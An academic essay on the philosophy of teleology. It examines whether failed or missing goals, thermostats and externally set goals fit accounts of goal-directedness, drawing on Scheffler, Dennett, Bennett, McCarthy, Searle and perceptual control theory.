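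Tugby traces the objection from failed and missing goals to a rejoinder by Taylor. The objection exposes a gap in the experimental test. An experimenter can learn that a machine follows lights by moving a light about, but needs a further step to say what the machine's goal was when there was no light.

### The cat at the mousehole

Dropping the requirement that behaviour reach its goal makes it hard to tell which goal the behaviour has. The philosopher Israel Scheffler identified this problem in 1963, when he considered making that change to Braithwaite's theory, and called it the difficulty of multiple goals. When a cat crouches in front of a mousehole and nothing comes out, its crouching fits the goal of catching a mouse, but also the goal of catching a bird. Many goals are consistent with everything the cat did, and there is no catch to help show which one it had.

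Tugby gives the example of his baby son, who must sometimes have cried at night while both parents slept through it. Perhaps he wanted milk, a cuddle, or to play. We would ordinarily say that he wanted something in particular, even though nobody found out what. But if a goal is only a pattern of behaviour, and the pattern fits milk and cuddles equally well, then there is no fact about which he wanted. The problem is therefore what determines which goal a system has, as well as how observers can identify it.

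### What the cat would have done

The obvious repair is to bring in behaviour that did not happen. No mouse appeared, but if one had, the cat would have gone after it. Nagel sometimes wrote in this way about his example of the blood. Tugby states the proposal for the cat roughly as follows:

- The cat's crouching is directed at catching a mouse if and only if, were a mouse to appear from the hole, the cat would catch it by persistent means.

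"By persistent means" requires the cat to adjust to what the mouse does, for example by running after it. The definition does not use words such as "goal" or "intention", so if it worked, it would explain goals without presupposing them.

The definition is too strict, because cats often miss. A clumsy cat that would never catch a mouse can still be waiting for one. We could change "would catch it" to "would pursue it", but pursuing a mouse means acting with the goal of catching it, so the definition would become circular. We could avoid the circularity by describing the pursuit only as movement, with the cat running wherever the mouse runs, but a cat that only wanted to play with the mouse might move in the same way.

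Tugby's main criticism comes from a debate about dispositions, which are properties such as being fragile or soluble. A glass can be fragile without ever breaking, just as a cat can hunt a mouse without ever catching one. Philosophers who tried to define "fragile" as "would break if struck" met a series of counterexamples. Tugby shows that critics of the theory of goals had often found similar counterexamples earlier.

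In some cases, the test itself removes the disposition. C. B. Martin imagined a live wire attached to a device that cuts the power at the instant a conductor touches the wire. The wire is live before the touch, yet no current would flow through the conductor. He called the device an electro-fink. In Tugby's version for goals, a cat is waiting to catch a mouse, but its owner produces some salmon just as a mouse appears. The cat loses interest in the mouse and does not catch it, although it had that goal until then. Nissen had described similar cases in 1981, thirteen years before Martin. In one, a person wants to unlock a door but would give up on seeing an intimidating lock, and in another, a person wants to lift a heavy weight but would pull a muscle as soon as he tried.

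The philosopher David Lewis answered Martin by adding the condition that a thing must keep the internal property underlying its disposition for as long as the process takes. In the cat's case, if a mouse appeared and the cat kept certain psychological and physical properties for long enough, it would catch the mouse. The salmon is then no longer a counterexample, because it changes what the cat wants. Tugby does not settle which properties the cat must keep. But if they are whatever makes up its wanting a mouse, the definition relies on the goal it is meant to define. Lewis's condition also makes the overshooting machine harder to explain. If the machine keeps its internal properties, *k* stays at 2.5 and the machine keeps missing the light, so the definition implies that it never had the goal of reaching the light.

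Interference can also come from outside the system. A large enough pile of uranium is disposed to undergo a chain reaction, but boron rods prevent the reaction by absorbing radiation, without changing the uranium. Tugby imagines a bird of prey living where its prey regularly cast strange shadows that disorientate the bird. The shadows would stop the bird from killing its prey, even though it is trying to and all its internal properties are unchanged.

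Other examples do the opposite and meet the definition without having the disposition or the goal. Lewis described a styrofoam dish that is not fragile but makes an annoying noise when struck, so someone nearby tears it apart. The dish would break if struck, but only because of that person. Similarly, Scheffler's cat would also go after a bowl of cream if one appeared, although it was not crouching there for cream.

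A defender might reply that we should ask what keeps the cat at the hole, not what would tempt it away. The cat would presumably leave if the smell of mice faded, but it stayed without there ever being any cream. This test separates the mouse from the cream. But the cat might also leave if the floor became cold, and it is not crouching there for the sake of a warm floor.

### Ruling out obstacles

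Adding "provided there are no obstacles" is meant to deal with the many counterexamples in which something gets in the way, but it requires a definition of "obstacle". The philosopher Andrew Woodfield considered a condition of this kind in 1976. Nobody could list everything that might keep a cat from a mouse. If an obstacle is anything that prevents the catch, the definition requires only that the cat would catch the mouse unless something stopped it, which is true of any cat and also of objects without goals, such as teapots.

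Tugby finds the same difficulty in another of Scheffler's examples, a dog that paws at the door of a cave. Suppose the dog's goal is to get out, but it is freezing outside and the dog would turn back as soon as it felt the cold. Defining this goal by what the dog would do in ideal conditions is circular, because we need to know that the dog is trying to get out to know that the cold is not ideal.

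A more promising definition of dispositions, by David Manley and Ryan Wasserman, requires only that the thing respond in a suitable proportion of cases. Applied to goals, it would allow for the clumsy cat that sometimes succeeds and for the occasional gift of salmon. It would not help with the machine that misses every time, or with the cream, which the cat would pursue in a large proportion of cases. Tugby finds the record of such definitions discouraging but does not claim to have proved that they must all fail.

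He also asks what makes it true that the dog would leave if the door opened. The natural answer is that it wants to get out, but then the goal explains the hypothetical behaviour and not the other way round. There is a better answer for a torpedo, which would have turned if the ship had turned because circuits connect its sensors to its rudder. An engineer can describe these circuits without mentioning goals. Hypothetical behaviour is still useful evidence of how the torpedo works, but the explanation now depends on what is inside it.

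### A representation of the goal

Okasha suggested looking inside the system for a representation of the goal. This works when the goal is missing, because a system can represent something that does not exist, just as an old map may show a stream that has since dried up. It also works for the cat example. If some state of the cat's brain represents a mouse and guides its crouching, then the mouse is its goal, even if it also likes cream very much.

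The philosopher Frederick Adams applied the idea to simple machines as well. In his view, a feedback system compares its present state with a representation of the target, not with the target itself. In a thermostat, the position of the dial might be the representation. Tugby objects that a thermostat has nothing like a mind and so cannot literally represent anything to itself. We can read the dial, but that only shows it represents a temperature to us.

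Okasha does not require a mind in this sense. Cognitive scientists commonly attribute representations to parts of organisms, below the level of conscious thought. The idea is more doubtful when applied to growth. A tadpole that dies early never becomes a frog. To say that it was still developing toward that goal, we might have to hold that its genes represent the adult frog. Some biologists and philosophers have defended the view that genes represent such outcomes, but it is more controversial than the view that brains represent the world.

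Garson's *Function and Teleology* brings out a different problem, which is circularity. Many philosophers hold, roughly, that a sign misrepresents when it fails to perform its function, much as a kidney can malfunction. But Tugby, like Nagel, holds that a thing has a function when it contributes to some goal of a system. If all of this were right, goals would be explained by representations, representations by functions, and functions by goals. At least one of these explanations must be rejected. Someone who wants to explain unreached goals by representation can avoid the circle by explaining functions by their history instead.

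### Selection and design

On the historical view that Garson describes, a thing can get its function from the past effects that explain why things of its kind exist now, so it can have a function that it fails to perform. A badly diseased kidney still has the function of filtering blood, because that is why animals have kidneys. A broken camera is still for taking pictures, because someone made it for that.

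In many cases of failure, a system's history can also be used to identify the goal it missed. The salmon swims upriver because its ancestors bred in the streams where they had hatched. A machine that overshoots a light has missed it because someone designed the machine with the purpose, as Rosenblueth and colleagues put it, of striking a luminous goal.

Whether history also identifies goals is less clear. As Wright's plankton example showed, what a behaviour is for can differ from what it is directed at. History can also be too coarse to identify a particular goal. If cats evolved to crouch because it helped their ancestors catch mice, voles and birds, this does not tell us which of these a particular cat is waiting for. Natural selection also depends on earlier success. One salmon, or a whole generation, can fail to get home, but some of their ancestors must have succeeded. Selection cannot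 have favoured finding the element that does not exist, because nobody has ever found it.

Design doesn't depend on earlier success, since people can build a machine for a purpose that nothing could ever achieve. But a designer's purpose may differ from the machine's goal. Tugby reports Rosenblueth and Wiener's point that a weapon might be organised to kill innocent people, against its designer's intention. He adds that explaining a machine's goal by a designer's intention only explains one kind of directedness by another. That is a serious objection for Nagel, who wanted to do without such notions, but not for someone who takes human intentions for granted.

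### Goals as powers

Tugby proposes that we stop trying to define goals in other terms. After definitions such as "would break if struck" ran into difficulties, some philosophers concluded that dispositions, or powers, are real properties that cannot be reduced to facts about what would happen. Salt is soluble even if it never touches water, and on this view its solubility explains why it would dissolve if it did. Tugby suggests that having a goal is likewise a power of a complex system, which the system can exercise from different starting points and despite obstacles. A power can exist without ever producing its effect, so a system can have a goal that it never reaches.

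Powers theorists disagree about what this directedness is. George Molnar held that powers are directed at their effects much as thoughts are directed at their objects, which implies that even an electron has something like a thought's directedness. Alexander Bird takes directedness to be a relation between properties. Nick Kroll treats it as basic, so that having a disposition is just being in a state directed at an end. In *Teleology*, Tugby finds Molnar's view implausible and Kroll's more promising.

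The proposal explains why failure is possible more easily than it identifies the goal in a particular case. A sleeping cat still has the power to catch mice, and a cat waiting at a mousehole also has the power to get cream, so we still need to know which power, if any, the cat is exercising. Kroll can say that activating a power starts a process directed at a certain end, but this assumes that there is already a fact about which end it is. The theory may also be too broad. If every power counts as a goal, then salt has the goal of dissolving, and Tugby leaves open how plastic and persistent a power must be to qualify.

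Tugby himself acknowledges that impossible goals are a further difficulty. People once tried to construct a square equal in area to a given circle using only a ruler and compasses, which mathematicians have since proved impossible. It is odd to say that those people had a power to do it, but easy to say that they had the idea of doing it. Representation therefore seems the better answer for creatures that can think about what they are trying to do, even if it does not extend to every machine or growing tadpole.

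### Must whatever has a goal be able to fail?

Some systems have goals that they never reach, so having a goal cannot mean reaching it or being certain to reach it. But it does not follow that every system with a goal must be able to fail. Suppose engineers improve a homing torpedo until no ship can escape it and none of its parts can break. If the torpedo had the goal of hitting ships when it missed half of them, it is hard to see why it would lose that goal once it could no longer miss.

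Surely no real torpedo could be so reliable, but that is because metal corrodes and circuits burn out, not because of what having a goal involves. The claim that a goal requires the possibility of failure therefore needs a separate argument, perhaps that a goal sets a standard, and that nothing can be a standard if falling short of it is impossible.

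## Does a thermostat have a goal?

A thermostat can fail, since on a cold enough night the room stays cold even though the boiler runs constantly. People who deny that it has a goal give other reasons. Some think it is absurd to treat a switch as if it had a mind, and others think that mentioning a goal adds nothing to a description of how the switch works.

### Three beliefs and one goal

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the computer scientist McCarthy (1979) defended ascribing beliefs and goals to thermostats, partly to provoke people who considered it sloppy. His example thermostat switches one degree either side of the chosen temperature, so when set to 20 °C it switches at 19 and 21 °C. McCarthy ascribes to it three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. On his account, the thermostat sends a message to the furnace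 when it believes the room is too cold or too hot. He ascribes no other beliefs to it, not even about whether the heat is on.

McCarthy considered it legitimate to ascribe a mental state to a machine if doing so expresses the same information as it does about a person, and useful if it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. He conceded that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to a simple thermostat to understand it, but he found it helpful when a fault in his own heating made it too hot upstairs. He considered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was cold. In fact, a controller had "tried" to turn off the hot water but couldn't because a valve was stuck, and neither thermostat was mistaken.

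Describing a thermostat in terms of beliefs and goals helps in finding a fault, because it distinguishes a false belief from a failed attempt. But a plumber can make the same distinction by asking whether the fault is in a sensor or a valve. McCarthy also points out that the same three beliefs fit all thermostats, however they measure temperature.

Cybernetics offers an argument that a thermostat has a goal, and the argument does not depend on beliefs. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Goal-directedness* distinguishes a system that returns to equilibrium without doing any work, like a marble in a bowl, from a goal-directed system, which must intervene to maintain a state that would not otherwise be an equilibrium. If it is 5 °C outside, an unheated room cools toward 5 °C, and only the boiler keeps it near 20 °C. This criterion also excludes the pendulum with a battery-powered magnet beneath it,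 because the bob would come to rest in the same place with the magnet off.

However, intervening has to involve more than supplying energy. A hairdryer pointed upward can hold a table-tennis ball in its airstream, and the ball drifts back after a gentle nudge, but the hairdryer blows the same way wherever the ball is. The thermostat meets this stricter requirement because a fall in temperature changes what the boiler does.

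The psychologist Michael Tomasello also bases agency on feedback. In *Agency and Intentionality* (2025), he describes some organisms as feedback control systems that pursue goals, decide how best to pursue them in the current situation and monitor whether their behaviour is working. emptywheel's *Free Will, Agency, And Evolution*, a discussion of his 2022 book, compares such a system to a thermostat. Tomasello and colleagues had used a thermostat as an example in earlier work, and Perner and Doherty, commenting on that work, note that a thermostat can recognise when its goal has been reached.

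The comparison fits only part of Tomasello's description. A household thermostat has one way of warming a room, so it does not choose between means, and it does not check whether the boiler has lit. *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents* (Tomasello, 2025) describes a series of distinct, increasingly complex kinds of agent among the animals on the evolutionary line to humans. A thermostat could at best illustrate the feedback that these agents depend on.

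*Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* answers the objection that thermostats can't have goals by arguing that human goals must have evolved from minimal versions. It considers simple circuits that hold some quantity steady good candidates for the "hydrogen atom" of goal-directed activity. But an ancestor of something need not be a simple version of it. Birds are descended from animals that could not fly, and we don't say those animals had a minimal kind of flight. The same work finds minimal goal-directedness throughout physics, which would mean counting the marble as goal-directed too.

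### Searle's reply

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) denied that a "hunk of metal on the wall" has beliefs in the sense that people do. He said that he was asserting this without argument. In his view, the study of the mind starts from facts such as that humans have beliefs and thermostats do not, so a theory that denies these facts is false. He added that if thermostats, telephones and light switches had beliefs, the mind would be everywhere, and McCarthy's approach could not tell us what distinguishes minds from thermostats or livers. He thought that people talk as if such devices had beliefs because tools are extensions of human purposes.

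McCarthy (1980), in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, replied that he had never meant to ascribe beliefs to all machinery. He argued that ascribing beliefs to a system is useful only where it best expresses what somebody knows about the system. For example, an adult can tell a child that a candle held under the thermostat will "fool it" into thinking the room is too hot, and the child will understand what will happen. He compared the thermostat to the numbers 0 and 1, which it makes sense to include in a number system even though nobody would need one just to deal with empty sets and single objects.

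This rules out the light switch, but it does not meet Searle's demand that the difference between minds and other things lie in the things themselves rather than in the observer. The child learns something from the story about the candle and a heating engineer does not, although the thermostat is the same for both.

Even if Searle is right about belief, a thermostat might still have a goal in the broad sense that biologists use. A bacterium can have the goal of reaching oxygen without having the nervous, dogmatic or superstitious beliefs that Searle mentions. His objection therefore counts against calling a thermostat "goal-directed" in the narrow sense, which requires something like a belief and a desire.

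### Dennett's intentional stance

The philosopher Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, tried to make beliefs depend on a strategy of prediction without making them a matter of taste. He described three strategies:

- From the physical stance, we predict what a thing will do from its physical make-up and the laws of physics.
- From the design stance, we assume that it will work as designed. Anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it has a spring or a battery.
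- From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act accordingly.

In Dennett's view, anything whose behaviour we can reliably and extensively predict from the intentional stance really does have beliefs. Researchers have since built measures of goal-directedness on this idea. Dennett's criterion is not meant to include everything. A lectern stays where it is, as it would if it believed it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to remain there, but Dennett excludes it because we already knew that it would stay put and chose its beliefs to fit.

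We can also predict a thermostat without the intentional stance, but Dennett imagines Martians so good at physics that they could predict people without it too. They could foresee every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he telephones an order for 500 shares. If that were all they saw, he argues, they would miss a real pattern, because countless other movements, by him or someone else, would have placed the same order. Such patterns are objectively there, whether or not anyone chooses to look for them. With a thermostat, the Martians would miss very little, because it can call for heat only by closing one contact.

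### One rule for everything it does

In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, the philosopher Bennett makes this difference into a test. We might say that a thermostat does what it can to keep a room close to 68 °F, or that its switch closes when its temperature falls to 66 °F and opens when it rises to 70 °F. The second description covers all the same behaviour without mentioning a goal, so Bennett concludes that the first description is false.

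His general requirement, which he calls the unity condition, is that we may explain a system's behaviour by what it thinks and wants only if:

- some class of its behaviour falls under a single explanation of this kind, in which the system each time did what it thought would achieve the same sort of goal, and
- no single mechanical generalisation covers that class.

A mechanical generalisation links one kind of sensory input to one kind of movement, though both may vary in a few respects, such as direction or distance.

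The thermostat with limits of 19 and 21 °C is simple enough to check completely. Its only input is the temperature of its metal strip, and its only output is the position of its contact, which depends on that temperature and the contact's previous position. The temperature can be below, between or above the limits, and the contact can start open or closed, so there are six cases.

| Strip | Contact before | Mechanical rule | McCarthy's beliefs and goal |
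|---|---|---|---|
| Below 19 °C | Open | Closes | Too cold, so heat on |
| Below 19 °C | Closed | Stays closed | Too cold, so heat on |
| 19 to 21 °C | Open | Stays open | OK, so no change |
| 19 to 21 °C | Closed | Stays closed | OK, so no change |
| Above 21 °C | Open | Stays open | Too hot, so heat off |
| Above 21 °C | Closed | Opens | Too hot, so heat off |

The predictions from McCarthy's beliefs and from the rule always agree, because the three beliefs are the three temperature ranges under other names. Someone who knew only that the device aimed at 20 °C would predict less accurately. She would expect the heating to be on at 19.5 °C and off at 20.5 °C, and she would often be wrong, because the heating may be on or off between the limits. McCarthy's beliefs fit thermostats of many designs, but this gives them no advantage over the rule, which also fits those designs if we replace "strip"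 with "sensor".

Bennett supports his condition with the example of a chameleon that shoots out its tongue and catches a fly. We may think it wants the fly and believes this is the way to get it. But he expects that if we discovered a simple causal link between the fly's position and the tongue's movement, we would say, "Oh, so that's all it was!"

Donald Davidson objected to Bennett's test because he took it to mean that a creature could lose its claim to beliefs when somebody discovered its mechanism. Bennett replied that the test depends on whether there is a single mechanism, not on whether anyone knows about it. Christopher Peacocke objected that a creature with only one way of catching flies would fail. Bennett agrees that it would fail if one kind of stimulus always set off the movement, but says it would pass if it made the same movement in response to many different sights, sounds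 and smells.

These are good answers if the question is whether a creature has thoughts and wants. But Bennett's condition is less convincing when he applies it to "genuine teleology". It implies that a homing torpedo has no goal if all it does is turn toward the side with the stronger signal, and that an insect has none if it flies toward light by an equally simple mechanism. Bennett has shown that we can explain everything a thermostat does without mentioning a goal, but an unnecessary description may still be true. The whole device can be directed at a certain temperature even though its contact closes because the strip has cooled.

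### Adding a window and a blind

Suppose an engineer gives the device two motors, one for the window and one for a blind, as well as the heater. If a fall below 19 °C simply lit the boiler, shut the window and raised the blind all at once, one kind of input would still produce one fixed set of movements. Bennett remarks that an animal with only a simple input could not vary its movements to suit its circumstances except by magic. The engineer therefore adds an outdoor thermometer, a light sensor and a flame detector in the boiler. The device might then behave as follows:

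- On a bright winter morning, the room is at 18 °C and the boiler will not light. The blind goes up and the window stays shut.
- On a spring day, the room is at 17 °C and the air outside is at 22 °C. The window opens.
- On a summer evening, the room is at 24 °C and the air outside is at 17 °C. The window opens.
- On a summer afternoon, the room is at 24 °C and it is 31 °C and sunny outside. The window stays shut and the blind comes down.

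Opening the window warms the room in spring and cools it on the summer evening. The four occasions share no single kind of sensory input or movement, but each response tends to bring the room closer to 20 °C. Someone who knows this can predict that the device will somehow warm a cold room, much as Bennett says we can predict that an animal will somehow go after a rabbit.

The engineer could still write one rule for the heater, one for the window and one for the blind, and together they would predict every movement. The goal adds a reason for grouping the three rules together. For Bennett, whether to attribute beliefs and wants is a matter of degree. He rejects them when there is only one mechanism, accepts them readily when there are thousands, and regards many cases in between as "permissible but not very good". Three mechanisms would be near the bottom of that scale. Bennett's condition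 is only necessary, so meeting it does not prove that the device thinks anything. But being a machine does not count against the device, because the condition concerns the complexity of behaviour, not the difference between animals and artefacts (Bennett 1993, *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*).

### An open window and a broken heater

Suppose the boiler can supply 6 kilowatts, and the room loses 0.2 kilowatts for every degree it is warmer than the air outside. When it is 0 °C outside, keeping the room at 20 °C takes 4 kilowatts, so the simple thermostat has the boiler on about two-thirds of the time. If someone opens the window slightly, the loss might rise to 0.25 kilowatts per degree. The boiler then runs about five-sixths of the time, and the room stays near 20 °C. With the window wide open, the loss might be 0.4 kilowatts per degree. Keeping the room at 20 °C would then take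 8 kilowatts, more than the boiler can supply, so the boiler runs continuously and the room settles at 15 °C.

The thermostat is therefore persistent within limits, as Nagel's definition requires, but it has only one way of persisting. If the heater breaks, the contact closes and stays closed while the room cools to 0 °C, much as James's iron filings keep pressing against the card. McCarthy noticed the same limitation in his system at home. It could have dealt with the stuck valve by turning everything off until the house cooled, as he eventually did himself, but it could not detect that the valve had failed to close. The device with the blind does slightly better, because it can detect that the boiler has not lit and open the blind to let in the sun.

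### The room or the sensor?

If someone puts an ice pack on the sensor, the strip falls below 19 °C although the room is at 20 °C, so the boiler lights. It may heat the room to 25 °C or more before the ice melts and the strip passes 21 °C. If the goal is to keep the room at about 20 °C, the device is failing and making matters worse, but if the goal is to keep the strip at that temperature, it is overcoming an obstacle by the only means it has.

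McCarthy's candle does the reverse, warming the strip while the room cools. Saying that the candle fools the thermostat assumes that the thermostat is concerned with the room. McCarthy (1983) quotes instructions for an electric blanket that make the same assumption. They warn that a control on a cold window sill will "think" the entire room is cold and overheat the bed.

There is a good case that a thermostat's goal, if it has one, concerns the temperature of its sensor rather than the room's. Bennett's mechanical rule refers to the thermostat's own temperature, not the room's. William Powers developed perceptual control theory in the 1960s, and *Living Control Systems* describes it as treating behaviour as an organism's control of its own perceptions. For a thermostat, this implies that it controls the temperature it senses. Wright's method for finding what plankton track gives the same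 answer, because the thermostat follows the sensor's temperature when it differs from the room's.

But the same reasoning also counts against the strip's temperature being the goal. Bending a cold strip with a finger would open the contact, so the device apparently follows the bend rather than the temperature. By this reasoning, a falcon would be pursuing a pattern of light on its retina rather than a pigeon.

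Bennett allows for mistakes. An animal that goes after something inedible may be in a situation that is, given its senses, relevantly similar to ones in which it could get food. An iced strip is likewise similar to a strip in a cold room. But Bennett lets us mention food in explaining the animal's behaviour only if no single kind of stimulus is present on every occasion. The simple thermostat always responds to one kind of stimulus, a cold strip, so on his view we have no reason to mention the room.

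In his best-known discussion of the thermostat, Dennett begins by granting it about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on. He then withdraws most of what this implies, because the thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler. At most, he says, it believes that something unspecified is too far one way or the other and that it should correct this. The same mechanism could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it had a different sensor and output.

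Dennett then adds to the device step by step. He gives it an eye that can distinguish shivering people, an ear so that they can tell it how cold it is, and enough geography to infer that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. It also chooses its fuel, buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. With each addition, there are fewer other jobs the device could do without being reorganised. Eventually only one interpretation of its internal states is left in practice, although others always remain possible in principle. Dennett says that the device then has beliefs about heat and about this very room.

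The enriched device could also discount its thermometer if someone put an ice pack on it, because it could still detect people fanning themselves and complaining of the heat. Its sources of information all bear on the temperature of the room, and no single sensor has to stay at 20 °C for it to succeed. It would therefore be reasonable to say that its goal concerned the room.

By the cybernetic argument, a simple thermostat has a goal in the broad sense, but taken by itself that goal seems to be only to keep its sensor between two temperatures. Nothing in its behaviour supports saying that it aims to keep the room warm. That aim belongs to whoever wanted the room warm, chose the setting and put the thermostat on a wall where the sensor would usually be about as warm as the air in the rest of the room.

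## Must a goal be set by the system that pursues it?

A thermostat holds its sensor near 20 °C because someone turned the dial to 20. Many people would say for that reason that the goal is not the thermostat's own, and some would add that a borrowed goal is no goal at all. But "its own goal" can mean at least three things:

- The goal is stored in the system, so that something inside it fixes what it steers toward.
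- The system chose the goal.
- It matters to the system whether it reaches the goal.

A thermostat's goal is its own only in the sense that the thermostat stores it. The user chose the setting, and the thermostat is no better or worse off whatever the room's temperature.

A human body keeps itself near 37 °C, and a change of several degrees can kill. Nobody chose this temperature or can change it by deciding to, but it does seem to depend on something inside the body, because illness can raise it. *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose*, a chapter of *The Things We Do*, describes how this happens in a fever. At first the patient shivers and reaches for blankets, although she is already warmer than normal, because her body's target temperature has risen. When the fever breaks, the target falls again and she sweats until she has cooled to it.

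Suppose a sergeant orders a soldier to dig a hole and fill it in again. The soldier remembers the order and digs around a rock that is in his way, so the goal is stored in him. He does not care about the hole and would gladly leave it undug if the sergeant forgot about it. Whether he chose the goal depends on what counts as choosing. He did not think of it, but he agreed to it, which no thermostat does. *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* illustrates the difference with a car. Pressing a button changes the cruise control's target speed directly, but a passenger can only ask the driver to slow down, and a driver who wants to annoy the passenger may speed up instead.

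### Serving a purpose and having one

In *Organisms as Agents*, Nahas (2025) traces the demand that a system own its goals back to Aristotle and Kant. A knife gets its purpose from the person who makes or uses it, whereas an organism grows, survives and reproduces through its own activity.

In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that cyberneticists had confused serving a purpose with having one. A torpedo serves the purpose of the navy that fires it, but on his view only living things have purposes, because only they have needs. An animal has to keep taking in matter and energy to go on existing, while a machine still exists when it is switched off.

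Jonas gives a good reason for thinking that outcomes matter to animals and not to thermostats. His contrast is less sharp than it looks, because tardigrades, which are tiny animals, can dry out, almost stop their metabolism and revive when wet. More importantly, an animal's needs explain why it has some of its goals, but it doesn't follow that something without needs has no goals.

The philosopher of biology Daniel Nicholson drew a similar line between machines and organisms in 2013. He argued, as López-Díaz and Gershenson report in *A Matter of Time* (2026), that a designer or user assigns a thermostat its function, while the parts of an organism get theirs from helping to maintain the organism. For example, the heart pumps blood and the blood keeps the heart alive, but the boiler a thermostat controls does nothing to build or repair the thermostat. López-Díaz and Gershenson add that a flame,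 a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all be stable, though the standards that govern their stability have different origins. They do not think this contrast alone can separate every organism from every possible machine.

Nicholson's argument concerns functions rather than goals. The faulty torpedo that homes in on its own ship still has the function its designers gave it, but it is no longer steering toward an enemy. This case is hard to reconcile with Nahas's claim that a goal must originate in an agent to whom we can ascribe it, because no agent had the goal of hitting that ship, unless the torpedo itself counts as an agent.

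Blood clotting raises a similar difficulty. *Mistakes in action* (Hill, Oderberg and colleagues, 2025) treats clotting as goal-directed but warns against using "goal-directed" and "having a goal" interchangeably. Platelets, the cell fragments that start a clot, respond to a short sequence of amino acids on collagen, a protein that an injury exposes, rather than to the injury itself. Clotting can go wrong, since clots can form too late or in an artery where they do harm. The outcome matters to the person, who may know nothing about platelets, but it would be strange to say that it matters to the platelets, which did not choose anything.

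### How a behaviour starts and stops

Barandiaran and Rama make a more detailed case for ownership in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, a 2025 preprint, where they set three requirements for genuinely goal-directed behaviour.

The goal must shape the behaviour from the start, or from the point at which the behaviour becomes goal-directed. If someone finds a 50-euro note by chance on a walk, the walk was not directed at finding it, but bending down to pick it up is directed at getting it.

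**Adaptive execution.** The agent must be capable of roughly what Nagel called persistence and plasticity.

**Meaningful termination** requires that what the agent does next depends on whether it has succeeded. It moves on after success, but after failure it may repeat the attempt, adjust it, try something else or give up in favour of another goal. A faulty washing machine that runs the same programme over and over does not meet this requirement.

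Barandiaran and Rama illustrate the last two requirements with a guest at a party who wants ginger ale in her favourite glass. She looks in the refrigerator and the pantry, tries a shop and finds the drink in a café. Then she goes back to look for the glass. Getting the drink is a means to the whole treat, which serves her comfort and her sense of who she is. If every way of reaching one goal fails, she can look for another way to serve the goal above it. The highest goal is to maintain the agent's whole organised web of habits and skills. Barandiaran and Rama do not count every state in which a system ends up as a goal, because the main goal of every living thing would then be to die.

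Barandiaran and Rama's third requirement is meant to exclude a robot that stops when it has finished a task, since it may only have reached the end of its instructions and be indifferent to the result. But a warehouse robot might look for a box, find the shelf empty, search the next aisle, report the box missing and start on another order. The order shapes how its behaviour begins, the behaviour adapts, and success and failure lead to different next steps. Barandiaran and Rama could still call this robot indifferent, because its tasks do not help to sustain a web of habits on which its own identity depends. Self-maintenance is then the deciding condition, and the three requirements give no independent reason to think that goals require it.

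Some human goals also don't seem to serve self-maintenance. A man who saves his friends by throwing himself on a grenade achieves his goal but dies. It seems more accurate to say that he was trying to save his friends than to say, as Barandiaran and Rama could, that he was preserving his identity as a loyal friend rather than his body.

### Direction from outside

Babcock and McShea deny that a system's direction must come from within. On their theory, a system is goal-directed when a larger structure, which they call a field, surrounds and guides it. For example, a torpedo moves through the sound spreading from a ship. Because the sound is present wherever the torpedo strays, it can bring the torpedo back on course. *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology* (McShea and Babcock, 2024) gives the example of a dung beetle, which rolls its ball away from the dung pile in a straight line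 so that other beetles don't steal it. Uneven ground keeps pushing the beetle off course, and it uses the Milky Way to correct itself. Similarly, a sunflower has mechanisms for turning its head, but they contain no information about where the sun is.

McShea and Babcock argue that "inside" and "outside" mean little until we say inside or outside what. In an embryo, many cells together produce chemical gradients that guide how each cell develops. These gradients are outside the cells but inside the embryo. A theorist who looks only at the organism's boundary would call the embryo's development self-directed and a sunflower's turning toward the sun externally directed, although in both cases something larger guides a smaller thing within it. Their theory also counts a marble in a bowl as goal-directed to a very low degree, because gravity guides it.

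The examples show that a system often needs something outside it to find its way, but not that the outside thing supplies the goal. If an engineer swaps two wires so that the torpedo turns away from noise, the torpedo will avoid ships even though the sound in the water is the same as before. Similarly, two beetles can leave one pile in different directions under the same sky. Each uses its surroundings to detect which way it is heading, but something in the beetle settles which direction it keeps to. This supports the idea that a goal must be stored in the system, at least in the minimal sense that its wiring fixes what it steers toward. It doesn't support the idea that the system must have chosen the goal, since the engineer did the torpedo's wiring.

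### Where the choosing stops

Perceptual control theory explains how a system could set some of its goals itself. Powers proposed that the nervous system consists of feedback loops arranged in levels, and that each loop has its own set point, or reference value. Only the lowest loops act on muscles. Higher loops change the reference values of the loops below them.

*A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* gives the example of Mary in San Francisco, whose son is in hospital in New York. Her wish to be a good mother sets the goal of visiting him, which sets the goal of buying a ticket, then of telephoning an airline, and so on down to the tension in her arm muscles. In a simple demonstration of two of these levels, a person holds an arm out straight and agrees to drop it as soon as they feel a push from above. When the push comes, they resist it for a fraction of a second before lowering the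 arm. According to the theory, the lower loop is still holding the arm in its old position because the higher loop has not yet changed the lower loop's reference value. The result fits the theory, but any theory in which reflexes are faster than decisions would also predict it.

The same work claims that living things differ from engineered devices because their reference values come from within. Yet one of Powers's own simulations is a robot arm that keeps its fingertip on a moving target. Three upper loops measure the gap between fingertip and target and continually set new joint angles for three lower loops to reach. So the arm sets its own lower goals, much as Mary does, but the programmer supplied the top goal of keeping the gap at zero.

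Mary did not choose all of her highest goals either. If we keep asking why a man is walking to the shop, we may learn that he wants to buy a newspaper so that he can check share prices, get rich and retire at sixty, but eventually there are no further answers. *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* looks to evolution, which no animal chose, for the rest of the explanation.

A system that has goals cannot have chosen every one of them in pursuit of an earlier goal. Suppose that a goal belongs to a system only if the system chose it, and that choosing a goal always means selecting it in pursuit of an earlier goal of one's own. The system must then have chosen that earlier goal in pursuit of a still earlier one, and so on without end. A system with a finite past could not have a first goal, so it could not have any goals.

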